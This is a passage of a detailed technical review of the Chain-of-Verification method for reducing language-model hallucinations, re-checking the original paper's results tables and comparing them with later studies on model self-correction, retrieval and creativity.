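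Unlike ChatProtect and SelfCheckGPT, CoVe needs more calls when sentences contain more facts. At ChatGPT's average of 4.4 facts per sentence, five sentences would contain 22 facts. Checking all of them would take CoVe 1 + 5 + 44 = 50 calls, which is more than ChatProtect needs and twice as many as SelfCheckGPT needs.

### The list questions

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested CoVe on four tasks, always using greedy decoding. They compared it with Llama 65B's ordinary few-shot answers and with Llama 2 70B Chat, an instruction-tuned model that received no worked examples. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting on the chat model by adding "Let's think step by step," which usually makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers.

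Two of the tasks ask for lists. The first has 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The second has 55 questions, such as "Name some Endemic orchids of Vietnam", based on Wikipedia categories. The second set is harder, partly because each question has only about eight right answers, compared with about 600 for a typical Wikidata question.

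The table shows the average number of right and wrong answers per question, followed by precision.

| Model and method | Wikidata: right | Wrong | Precision | Categories: right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.55 | 3.93 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 6.85 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, chain-of-thought | 0.75 | 8.92 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 11.1 | 0.03 |
| Llama 65B, few-shot | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 4.05 | 0.12 |
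| Llama 65B, CoVe joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.69 | 0.15 |
| Llama 65B, CoVe two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.21 (see below) |
| Llama 65B, CoVe factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 1.52 | 0.22 (see below) |

On the Wikidata questions, two-step CoVe raised precision from 0.17 to 0.36, mainly by removing wrong names. Few-shot Llama gave about 165 wrong names across the 56 questions, and two-step CoVe gave about 38. The number of right names also fell, from about 33 to 21.

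These totals are small, so small differences between the variants mean little. Both variants gave the same number of right names, and the factored variant's precision is 0.32 rather than 0.36 only because it gave about six more wrong ones.

#### Two rows that don't add up

Precision is the number of right answers divided by the total number of answers, with all the answers pooled together. For few-shot Llama on Wikidata, this gives 0.59/(0.59 + 2.95) = 0.17, as reported. The same calculation reproduces all but two of the precision scores in the table.

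For the two-step variant on the category questions, the calculation gives 0.50/(0.50 + 0.52) = 0.49, but the reported value is 0.21. For the factored variant, it gives 0.52/(0.52 + 1.52) = 0.25, but the reported value is 0.22. Both mismatches appear in the 2023 preprint and the published version.

The two-step row probably contains a misprint. A precision of 0.21 with 0.50 right answers would mean about 1.9 wrong answers per question, which is close to the numbers for the other variants. The printed number of wrong answers, 0.52, is also the number of right answers in the row below, so someone may have copied it by mistake. If the printed counts are correct, though, the two-step variant was by far the best on this task.

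The paper's claim that the factored variant did best on the category questions is therefore weakly supported. Even by the reported scores, its precision is only 0.01 higher, at 0.22 to 0.21. The improvement over the few-shot baseline is better supported, since precision rises from 0.12 to at least 0.21 whichever figures are right.

### The closed-book questions

The third task has 418 questions from the MultiSpanQA dataset, each with several short answers. For example, the answers to "Who invented the first printing press and in what year?" are Johannes Gutenberg and 1450. The dataset supplies a passage to read, but the researchers left it out so the model had to answer from memory.

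| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, chain-of-thought | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Llama 65B, few-shot | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Llama 65B, CoVe joint | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Llama 65B, CoVe factored | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting claims can't improve recall, so CoVe must have added some right answers as well as removing wrong ones. This makes sense for questions like the one about the printing press, where checking the year can give the model the right year to replace a wrong one. Checking Hillary Clinton's birthplace, by contrast, can reveal that she doesn't belong on the list but can't produce another New Yorker.

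### The biographies

The last task is to write biographies in response to Min and colleagues' prompt. The biographies' FActScores were calculated using the Llama-based estimator with retrieval and the masked-token check.

| Model and method | Facts per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 64.9 | 41.3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, chain-of-thought | 49.0 | 41.1 |
| Llama 65B, few-shot | 16.6 | 55.9 |
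| Llama 65B, CoVe joint | 12.8 | 60.8 |
| Llama 65B, CoVe factored | 11.7 | 63.7 |
| Llama 65B, CoVe factor+revise | 12.3 | 71.4 |

CoVe raised the score by 15.5 points, but the average biography also became about a quarter shorter, so part of the gain may come from dropping doubtful facts instead of correcting them.

The researchers argue that length doesn't explain differences in the scores. When they cut Llama 2 Chat's biographies to ten sentences, the score rose only from 41.3 to 42.7. This is a weak test. ChatGPT's biographies had about 35 facts in eight sentences, so ten sentences from Llama 2 Chat probably still contained far more facts than a CoVe biography. Cutting off the end of a text also removes facts by position, whereas CoVe removes those the model failed to confirm.

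#### The chat model as a baseline

Llama 2 70B Chat did worse than few-shot Llama 65B on all four tasks, and chain-of-thought prompting did not improve its results. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that neither instruction tuning nor chain-of-thought prompting reduces hallucinations.

Their comparison can't support such a broad conclusion. Llama 65B and Llama 2 70B Chat are built on different base models, and only Llama 65B saw worked examples. Those examples showed the expected length and form of an answer, while the chat model tended to add unrequested material. The researchers told the chat model to give only the answers, separated by commas, and used another program to pick out the names. They acknowledge that this works less well for MultiSpanQA, where some answers aren't names.

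The MultiSpanQA scores suggest that format mattered a lot. The chat model found slightly more of the correct answers than few-shot Llama 65B, with a recall of 0.40 against 0.38, but its precision was only 0.13. Chain-of-thought also produced the most correct names of any method on the Wikidata questions, but with nearly nine wrong ones per question. A fairer test would have given the chat model the same worked examples.

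### Which part of the method helped

Comparing the variants separates some of the causes of the improvement. On biographies, joint CoVe raised the score by 4.9 points over the few-shot draft. Hiding the draft and separating the questions added another 2.9 points, and the explicit comparison added 7.7.

Dhuliawala and colleagues emphasise that hiding the draft prevents the model from repeating its mistakes. Their results support this, since every variant that hid the draft did better than the joint one. But hiding the draft often helped less than checking itself did. On the Wikidata questions, joint CoVe raised precision by 0.12, and hiding the draft added at most another 0.07. On MultiSpanQA, joint CoVe raised F1 by 0.07, and hiding the draft added another 0.02. Hiding the draft accounted for most of the improvement only on the category questions.

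The comparison step had the largest effect on biographies and didn't make them shorter than those from the factored variant. But the researchers report factor+revise only for biographies, so we don't know whether it would have helped as much on lists. It may help less there, because comparing a birthplace with a city is easier than comparing a paragraph with a dozen separate answers. The researchers also don't report margins of error or test different worked examples, which can affect a base model's answers.

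In the paper, only about 17% of the names in Llama's Wikidata lists were right, but about 70% of its answers to the checking questions were, which helps explain why checking works. These percentages describe different tasks, so they don't mean the model became four times as accurate about the same facts. The model has to generate the names of people who meet two conditions when it writes a list, but it only has to recall one fact about a named person when it answers a checking question.

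### Did CoVe beat a system with web search?

Dhuliawala and colleagues claim that CoVe made Llama 65B more accurate than PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Llama with factor+revise scored 71.4 and PerplexityAI scored 61.6. The 61.6 comes from Min and colleagues, whose human annotators had given the same PerplexityAI biographies a score of 71.5.

| System | Estimated FActScore | FActScore from human labels |
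|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 41.1 | 42.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| PerplexityAI | 61.6 | 71.5 |
| Llama 65B, CoVe factor+revise | 71.4 | not measured |

CoVe's lead of 9.8 points is slightly smaller than the estimator's error of 9.9 points for PerplexityAI, so the comparison doesn't show that CoVe was more accurate.

The scores of 71.4 and 71.5 also can't be called a tie, because the first comes from a program and the second from people. The estimator may have been about right for CoVe, as it was for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which also wrote from memory. Or it may score any very accurate text too low, because such text has many supported facts it could wrongly reject and few unsupported ones it could wrongly accept, so its errors are less likely to cancel out. CoVe's true score would then be higher than 71.4. Human labels for a sample of CoVe's biographies would settle the question,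 but the paper doesn't include any.

The researchers could also have used Min and colleagues' other recommended estimator, whose score for PerplexityAI was within a point of the human one.

PerplexityAI's biographies also contained far more facts, 40.8 on average against 12.3 for CoVe's. If we use the human score for PerplexityAI and the estimated score for CoVe, that is roughly 29 supported facts per biography against 9. PerplexityAI also lost some points for facts that were irrelevant, not false.

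The claim that CoVe beat ChatGPT is stronger, because CoVe led by almost 13 points and the estimator was only 0.4 points off for ChatGPT. But this lead is only in precision. ChatGPT's biographies were nearly three times as long as CoVe's and contained about 20 supported facts.

#### Very rare people

PerplexityAI was more accurate than CoVe on what the paper calls "very rare facts", even though the estimator scored PerplexityAI too low, while CoVe did better on frequent facts.

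These labels describe the people in the biographies, not the individual facts, so a biography of a "very frequent" person can still contain obscure facts. For each person, Min and colleagues counted Wikipedia mentions and views of the person's page, and used the larger number. A person is "very rare" if that number is below 100 and "very frequent" if it is at least 100,000.

If the estimator scored PerplexityAI too low by a similar amount in every group, PerplexityAI's real lead on very rare people was larger than the paper shows. CoVe's lead on better-known people would shrink and might disappear in some groups. The general pattern is still believable, because a model trained on very little text about someone can't correct its draft by answering more questions about them, whereas a search engine might find a page about them.

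### Against other ways of checking a draft

The published version of the paper adds a comparison in which GPT-3 wrote the drafts. The table also includes the other SelfCheckGPT settings that the researchers tried. SelfCheckGPT removes sentences that the model's other answers don't support, and a stricter setting removes more of them. It judges support with either a small classifier or a language model, depending on the version.

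| Method | FActScore | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, few-shot | 45.3 | 15.6 |
| ChatProtect | 48.5 | 14.6 |
| SelfCheckGPT with classifier, lenient | 53.0 | 8.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT with classifier, medium | 60.6 | 6.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT with classifier, strict | 76.5 | 3.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT with language model, lenient | 53.0 | 10 |
| SelfCheckGPT with language model, medium | 56.8 | 8.4 |
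| SelfCheckGPT with language model, strict | 61.7 | 6.3 |
| CoVe factor+revise | 68.6 | 9.0 |

(The labels here follow the paper's detailed results. Its main table swaps the names of the two versions of SelfCheckGPT.)

Dhuliawala and colleagues say that CoVe outperforms all of these methods, but the strictest classifier scored higher, at 76.5. They left that setting out of the main comparison because it removes so much text, which is reasonable, since a biography with three facts is not much use. Among methods that kept at least eight facts, the best alternative scored 56.8, almost 12 points below CoVe.

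This result is the paper's best evidence that CoVe does more than shorten answers, because it compares methods at a similar answer length. It also shows that CoVe can work with a model other than Llama. But the table lists CoVe's models as "GPT-3 + InstructGPT", which suggests that InstructGPT did at least some of the checking. If so, the result doesn't show how well GPT-3 can check itself.

### Running it on instruction-tuned models

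Few people now use a base model with worked examples, as these experiments did. Later researchers often give an instruction-tuned model a plain request for each step. For example, in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran CoVe this way on models including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

Leaving out the examples can change what the last step produces. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) tested CoVe without examples on 819 news summaries, many of which contained planted errors. One summary called a new image from the James Webb Space Telescope old and said it had allowed biologists, instead of astronomers, to see into the distant universe. Using Bing search results as evidence, CoVe caught the error about biologists, but the rewritten text mostly described the telescope's purpose and mentioned the image only at the end.

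The researchers also tested RARR, a similar method whose prompts contained six worked examples, and it stayed much closer to the original summaries. They plausibly attribute the difference to the examples, although the prompts also differ in other ways. With CoVe, Llama 3.1 70B wrote even longer rewrites than GPT-4o mini, the study's main model. To correct an answer without turning it into a different one, a CoVe prompt should therefore include examples of small edits, or at least an instruction to keep everything the checks didn't contradict.

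*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) adapts the method from factual questions to mathematics, using two to four questions about the steps of a solution. It uses the factored variant as the stronger baseline because that variant keeps the model from repeating its original reasoning. With four questions, this takes seven model calls.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

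Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that CoVe reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. In their best result on lists, almost two-thirds of the names left after verification were wrong.

"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" tests only false statements of fact. A model can also make errors in reasoning or in opinions, and a list of short factual questions may not reveal them. For instance, an argument could pass every check if each step is true but the conclusion doesn't follow.

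"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" acknowledges that the extra text makes answers more expensive to produce. If a product displays the verification questions and answers, users get some idea of why the model changed its draft, but they still have to check other sources to find out whether the answers are right.

The most basic limit is the model's own knowledge. If it learned the wrong birthplace for a politician, it may give that birthplace in both the draft and the check, in which case the rewritten answer will keep the error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same criticism and describes the problem as especially serious in fields such as engineering, where answers depend on detailed and current information. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest letting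 the model look up the answers to its checking questions, but they did not test this.

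## Can a model check its own facts?

Chain-of-Verification uses the same weights to write a draft and to check it, so it isn't obvious why the check should be any more accurate. The method depends on four premises:

1. A model answers a narrow question more accurately than it states the same fact in a long text.
2. The checking questions reach the draft's false claims.
3. The answers to those questions don't repeat the draft's mistakes.
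4. The rewrite removes false claims and keeps true ones.

### Are short questions easier than long answers?

Dhuliawala and colleagues base the first premise on a gap in Llama 65B's accuracy. The model answered 70% of the checking questions correctly, but only 17% of the names in its Wikidata lists were right.

The two figures come from different tasks, though. A model could know birthplaces equally well in both and still get these scores, because it can add a name to a list without first recalling where that person was born.

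The gap suggests that the model contained information it didn't use while writing the list. It is weaker evidence that a model is more accurate about the *same* fact in a short answer than in a long one. Researchers could test this by taking every date and birthplace in a set of biographies, asking for each in a separate prompt, and comparing the error rates.

A check that is right 70% of the time is also less impressive than it sounds. About 83% of the names were wrong, so a program that rejected every name would make the right decision 83% of the time (and leave an empty list). A useful check has to treat right and wrong names differently. On the Wikidata questions, two-step CoVe kept about 64% of the right names and 23% of the wrong ones, if we assume that the rewrite only deleted names. A right name was therefore about 2.8 times as likely to survive. This ratio determines the improvement:

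odds after = odds before × (share of true claims kept / share of false claims kept)

The odds here are the number of true claims per false claim. They rise from 0.20 (0.59/2.95) to 0.56, which corresponds to the reported precision of 0.36.

### Do the questions reach the false claims?

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared three kinds of checking question on the Wikipedia category lists. The table gives the precision of the final lists for each kind. Without checking, precision was 0.12.

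| Checking questions | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| Template ("Does X answer the question?") | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes-or-no questions written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open questions written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions only when the model answered without its draft in the prompt. When the draft was included, both kinds worked equally well, perhaps because the model could copy from it in either case.

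The differences are small for the amount of data. The factored variant's final lists contained about 112 names in total by the paper's counts, so a precision of 0.22 has a standard error of about 0.04. The 0.03 difference between yes-or-no and open questions could easily be due to chance.

However, Dhuliawala and colleagues offer some other evidence for a difference. They found that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims put to it as yes-or-no questions, whether the claims were right or wrong, but they give only a few examples.

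Other models flag too much as hallucinated. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well models detect invented citations, includes four open-weight Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without search tools, they called nearly every citation hallucinated. The 4B model flagged 95.9% of them and the 14B model 98.5%. All four models' verdicts had almost no correlation with whether the citations were real, yet their median stated confidence was 0.95. The citations came from a dataset rather than the models' own drafts, but the result is a warning against asking a small model for a verdict.

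Self-checking can also miss a false claim because no question tests it. "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" tests his birthplace but not whether he is a politician. In a biography, the model lists the facts to check and may leave out a false claim. The published scores cover only the final texts, so we can't tell how many of the remaining errors had no question and how many had one that the model answered wrongly.

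### Does the check repeat the draft's mistakes?

Suppose a draft contains ten claims, four of them false, so its precision is 0.60. The model checks every claim and deletes those it rejects. The table shows the average result for four checkers.

| Checker | True claims kept | False claims kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
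| Right about all true claims and half of false ones | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Right about 80% of true claims and half of false ones | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| Right about 80% of true claims and no false ones | 4.8 | 4.0 | 0.55 |

The checkers in the top two rows are both right about eight claims in ten, but the one that errs only on false claims improves the draft much less. We therefore can't predict how much a checker will help from its overall accuracy. The checker in the last row accepts every false claim and makes the draft worse. Precision rises only if the checker rejects a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones.

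Answering in a separate prompt prevents the model from copying its draft, but the answer still comes from the same weights. Misconceptions are hard to catch this way because the model may repeat a myth, such as the goldfish's three-second memory, even when the question is reworded. Huang's 2026 review argues more generally that a model can repeat a widely memorised misconception consistently and confidently. Agreement between a model's answers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a reliable outside record.

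This is an argument rather than a measured result. One way to test it would be to run CoVe on TruthfulQA and count how often the verification step agrees with a false draft.

The Wikidata results are weak evidence that the model repeats its original errors when it checks its own list. A wrong name should stay on the list only if the model answers "Where was X born?" with the city in the user's request. Random mistakes would rarely name that city. Yet about 23% of the wrong names remained after two-step CoVe, although the model answered only about 30% of the checking questions wrongly. Many of those wrong answers may have repeated the error that put the name on the list. However, some of the remaining names may have been people with the right birthplace but the wrong profession, who would pass the check, and the model may have ignored some of its answers when it rewrote the list.

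Invented details should be easier to catch than misconceptions. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. If one of those dates appeared in a draft, a separate question would probably produce another, and the model could delete the claim without knowing the right answer. Under Kim and colleagues' distinction, a check can remove an error whenever the model's answers disagree, but can correct it only if some wording of the question produces the right answer.

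Disagreement between a model's answers is not always a sign of error, though. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement could identify wrong formation energies, the energy changes when compounds form from their elements. They drew eight answers from a model and flagged a claim if the answers disagreed too much. For Claude Sonnet 5, this method flagged 94% of all the formation energies and 94% of the correct ones, because the numbers varied whether or not the original answer was right.

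Adding this disagreement signal to a checker that looked up values in a database raised the share of errors caught from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The signal did not supply the correct value, and the model got only 46% of the flagged answers right when it tried again.

### Does the rewrite keep what is true?

Deleting claims at random makes a text shorter without making it more accurate. We can estimate what CoVe deleted from the biographies by multiplying the average number of facts by the FActScore.

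| Llama 65B biographies | Facts | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| CoVe joint | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| CoVe factored | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| CoVe factor+revise | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

(These counts are approximate, because FActScore gives short and long biographies equal weight, and the automatic estimator makes mistakes.)

Factor+revise removed almost four unsupported facts from the average biography and about half a supported one, which is good evidence that it did more than shorten the text. The factored variant removed fewer unsupported facts and nearly two supported ones, so comparing each answer with the draft, as factor+revise does, seems to have protected true claims as well as exposing false ones. The same calculation for the GPT-3 drafts shows a loss of about 0.9 supported facts and 5.7 unsupported ones.

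These are net changes, so the rewrite may have removed more of the original's supported facts than the table shows. For example, it may have deleted two and added one or two new ones.

On the Wikidata lists, CoVe deleted more than a third of the correct names. We should expect roughly that loss if about 30% of the checks were wrong, since CoVe keeps a correct name only if the model recalls the person's birthplace correctly. Rewriting can also damage a text in ways that can't be measured by counting facts. For example, it changed the emphasis of Vladika and colleagues' news summaries.

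### The case against self-correction

CoVe is one of a family of methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what they call intrinsic self-correction, where the model gets no outside information about whether its answer is right. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

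| Model | Maths: first answer | Maths: after two reviews | Common sense: first answer | Common sense: after two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Every model got worse when asked to review its own answers, and Llama 2, the only open-weight one, lost the most on mathematics. Two other wordings of the review prompt also lowered Llama 2's scores. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems, but when it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't judge whether their reasoning is correct, and that asking them to find problems may lead them to change a good answer.

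They also found three faults in earlier studies that had reported gains.

Some researchers stopped a model's revisions as soon as its answer matched the answer key, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the key, revising lowered the score from 75.8% to 41.8%.

Another fault is comparing methods that use different amounts of computation. Having several copies of a model debate a problem takes many more calls than generating a single answer. With nine responses per mathematics problem, debate scored 83.0%, while self-consistency, a majority vote among nine separate answers, scored 88.2%.

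Some earlier studies also used a careless first prompt followed by a careful correction prompt. In one task, the model had to write a text that used 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly require all of them, and self-correction raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, the model used 81.8% of the words on its first try, and self-correction then lowered the share to 75.1%.

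Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the wider literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and reached a similar conclusion. They argue that a fair test must start from the best first answer the model can give with the same information. By that standard, they found no convincing evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves in general tasks. They think the main difficulty is finding errors, since models can usually revise an answer when they get reliable feedback.

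Polat and colleagues' results from 2026 fit this account. When their checker flagged a wrong value and gave the model the right one from a database, the model corrected 80–97% of the errors. The checker caught between 19% and 94% of errors, depending on the type of claim.

### How much of the criticism applies to CoVe?

Kamoi and colleagues treat CoVe as an exception because a list of politicians splits into separate names, and checking one name is much easier than writing the list. They add that many real tasks can't be split like this. The exception is probably somewhat wider than lists, because biographies also split into separate facts and CoVe improved those too. (Kamoi and colleagues' table lists the model as PaLM 540B, but Dhuliawala and colleagues used Llama 65B.)

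CoVe also differs from the procedure that Huang and colleagues tested. Their models reviewed an answer that was still in their context, whereas factored CoVe hides the draft and asks the model for individual facts rather than a judgment of the draft. Huang and colleagues studied reasoning and acknowledge that self-correction might work elsewhere. CoVe can also improve a list just by removing doubtful names, which isn't possible with a multiple-choice answer or the result of a sum.

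The criticism about first prompts is harder to answer. The prompt for CoVe's biography drafts contained three worked examples but no instruction to leave out doubtful claims. A fair comparison would include such an instruction, since it might have achieved part of the same improvement in a single call.

Another useful baseline would be a majority vote, where researchers could generate ten lists and keep the names that appear in most of them. The comparison with SelfCheckGPT is a partial test of this, because SelfCheckGPT also uses repeated samples. CoVe was more accurate than SelfCheckGPT at a similar length.

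A recent test of a different method shows how much the baseline matters. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models break solutions to mathematics and science problems into steps, then certify or decline each solution. On one set of hard science questions, this raised precision by 31 percentage points, though the system answered only 35% of attempts. With the same number of output tokens and the same share of attempts answered, precision was 87.6% for the verifier and 82.9% for self-consistency. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so the verifier may have had no advantage.

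Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into the written reasoning of open-weight models as they solved mathematics problems. The models often corrected the errors as they continued, sometimes with an explicit acknowledgement, even without training for long reasoning. Silver and colleagues conclude that models may be better at correcting themselves than the literature suggests.

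However, a planted error is easier to catch than a natural one. It comes from the researchers, not from anything the model has learned, so the model has no particular reason to repeat it. Planted errors therefore satisfy the third premise almost by design. The experiment is good evidence that models can recover from a slip, but it provides little evidence about whether they can correct false beliefs.

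### CoVe on newer models

Tie and colleagues ran CoVe on seven sets of about 100 questions each and averaged the results over several open and closed models. For comparison, the table includes chain-of-thought prompting, which needs only one call.

| Questions | Ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought | CoVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several sources) | 80.8 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
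| GPQA (hard science) | 18.6 | 16.5 | 37.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 61.2 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 75.1 | 72.6 | 79.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 72.7 | 60.1 | 77.0 |

CoVe improved six of the seven scores, which conflicts with the declines that Huang and colleagues found for self-correction in general. But chain-of-thought did just as well with less compute on GSM8K and on HotpotQA, the dataset closest to factual recall.

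The large gain on GPQA is doubtful. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing should score about 25%, and a starting score of 18.6% suggests that the models often failed to give a usable answer. CoVe's extra steps may have corrected the format of the answers as well as their content. The paper also reports the gain inconsistently, as 23.24 points in the text and 18.85 in the table.

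The averages hide differences between models. Across the intrinsic methods as a group, Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy on algebra and programming, while Qwen 2.5 7B made modest gains. None of the seven sets requires writing a long factual text, the task on which CoVe had its best results in the original paper.

Polat and colleagues found that CoVe did not reduce errors on any type of claim they examined. They tested it on two open-weight models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, and two closed ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, with more than 500 prompts about chemicals and materials. A simpler prompt asking the models to criticize their own answers did no better. On formation energies, it raised the error rate from 31% to 38%, because it corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong.

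The open models Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek v4 Pro got 46% and 20% of their molecular formulas wrong. When they were given correct values from a database, those rates fell to 1% and 2%. The models could therefore revise their answers but couldn't supply the missing facts themselves. Errors were most common for recently developed drugs and other compounds that rarely appear in training data.

Polat and colleagues give a formula that separates the ways a correction method can fail:

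error after = e × (1 − d × r) + (1 − e) × f × b

Here e is the error rate before correction, d is the share of wrong answers the method flags, and r is the share of those it corrects. The second part measures the errors the method introduces, where f is the share of right answers it flags and b is the share of those it makes wrong.

For molecular formulas checked against the database, the initial error rate (e) was 0.22, the share of errors flagged (d) was 0.82, and the share of flagged errors repaired (r) was 0.97. Ignoring the few correct answers that checking broke, the error rate should fall to 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or about 4.5%. The measured rate was 4%. If a model without the database flagged just as many errors but repaired only one in ten, the error rate would fall only to about 20%, and breaking a few correct answers would cancel the gain.

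The difference in task probably explains much of the difference from the 2023 results. A list or biography gets more accurate when the model deletes a doubtful claim, but a question about a drug's formula has one right answer, which the model must either find or decline to give. The version of CoVe also differed. The test used four calls per prompt, which matches the two-step variant, so we can't tell from it whether separate prompts for each question or an explicit comparison with the draft would have done better.

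Some newer tests don't isolate the effect of self-checking. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) runs factor+revise, the variant that did best on biographies, on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Its version adds retrieved passages to the checking step, so any improvement could come from the passages.

### Do models that reason at length still benefit?

A model trained to write out long reasoning may already question its own work before it answers, so CoVe could help it less. Tie and colleagues report that self-correction methods gave such models only small gains and took much more time.

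The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to its starting score on most tasks, but it is debatable whether it counts as a reasoning model. Tie and colleagues classify it as one because its training drew on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, while others treat it as R1's non-reasoning counterpart. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that does reason at length, improved considerably on most of the tasks. These comparisons also average CoVe's results with those of other methods, including one that lowered scores sharply, so they could hide a benefit from CoVe alone.

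Longer reasoning does not seem to replace factual checking either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) varies how long models reason before answering the questions in SimpleQA Verified. Longer reasoning consistently improved accuracy only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both Gemini and GPT-5-mini hallucinated more the longer they reasoned. The most likely explanation for Gemini is that it attempted more questions, which would raise the number of both right and wrong answers.

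Polat and colleagues' failure with DeepSeek v4 Pro, which can also reason at length, suggests the same. But they capped replies at 900 to 1,400 tokens, depending on the test, which left little room for long reasoning. A better experiment would run factored CoVe on the same open model with reasoning on and off, and score the biographies it wrote.

### Does checking make a model less creative?

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* that CoVe slightly increased one kind of creativity. They had expected it to suppress the unusual associations that creative work often needs, along with unsupported claims.

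They distinguish convergent creativity, which means solving a problem correctly within its constraints, from divergent creativity, which means producing varied or unusual ideas. They used two tests:

- **Programming.** Models solved 199 problems under a growing list of restrictions. The divergent score is the share of techniques in a model's solution that do not appear in a collection of human solutions to the same problem.
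- **Stories.** Models revised stories to meet up to 39 requirements. The divergent score measures how rarely a story repeats the same short sequences of words.

The table shows how much CoVe changed the divergent scores, relative to each model's score without it.

| Model | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | up to about +12.5% | about +5% to +8% |
| Llama 8B | about +2% to +4% | about +5% to +8% |
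| Qwen-Coder 7B | about +2% to +4% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | −3% to +2% | about +2% |

Convergent creativity hardly changed. Banerjee and colleagues also tested retrieval and DoLa, a decoding method that compares predictions from different layers of the model. Retrieval had little effect on divergent creativity in the programming task, and DoLa mostly reduced it. They suggest that CoVe's questions lead a model to explore alternatives instead of keeping its first idea.

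The scores support a more modest conclusion. The programming score does not require a solution to work, so a model can raise its score with a strange technique that fails. The story score rewards varied wording, which is only part of what most readers would call creativity. None of the measures counts hallucinations, so the study doesn't show whether the runs with more divergent output were also more factual.

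CoVe also has the model write the text a second time, which might add variety by itself. Stories contain few facts to verify, but their wording still changed, which suggests that some of the effect comes from rewriting rather than checking. Asking the models to rewrite their drafts without checking questions would show how much of the effect comes from rewriting alone.

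## Retrieval, decoding and training as alternatives to self-checking

A model that checks its own draft can only use information it already has. Other methods correct errors using documents, internal signals that don't appear in the model's output, or further training. Each needs something that Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) does not, such as a search engine, access to the model's weights, or the hardware to retrain it.

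### Answering the checking questions from documents

CoVe can use outside evidence with only one change. For each checking question, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The model then answers from those passages instead of from memory. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that retrieve documents as they work, describes a version that also attaches citations to the revised text.

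CoVe's questions make good search queries. Huang points out that a single search works when the question names both the subject and the fact it asks for, as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" does. A question about the birthplace of a film's director is harder because the system has to find the director's name first. If it gets the wrong name, later searches can return accurate passages about the wrong person.

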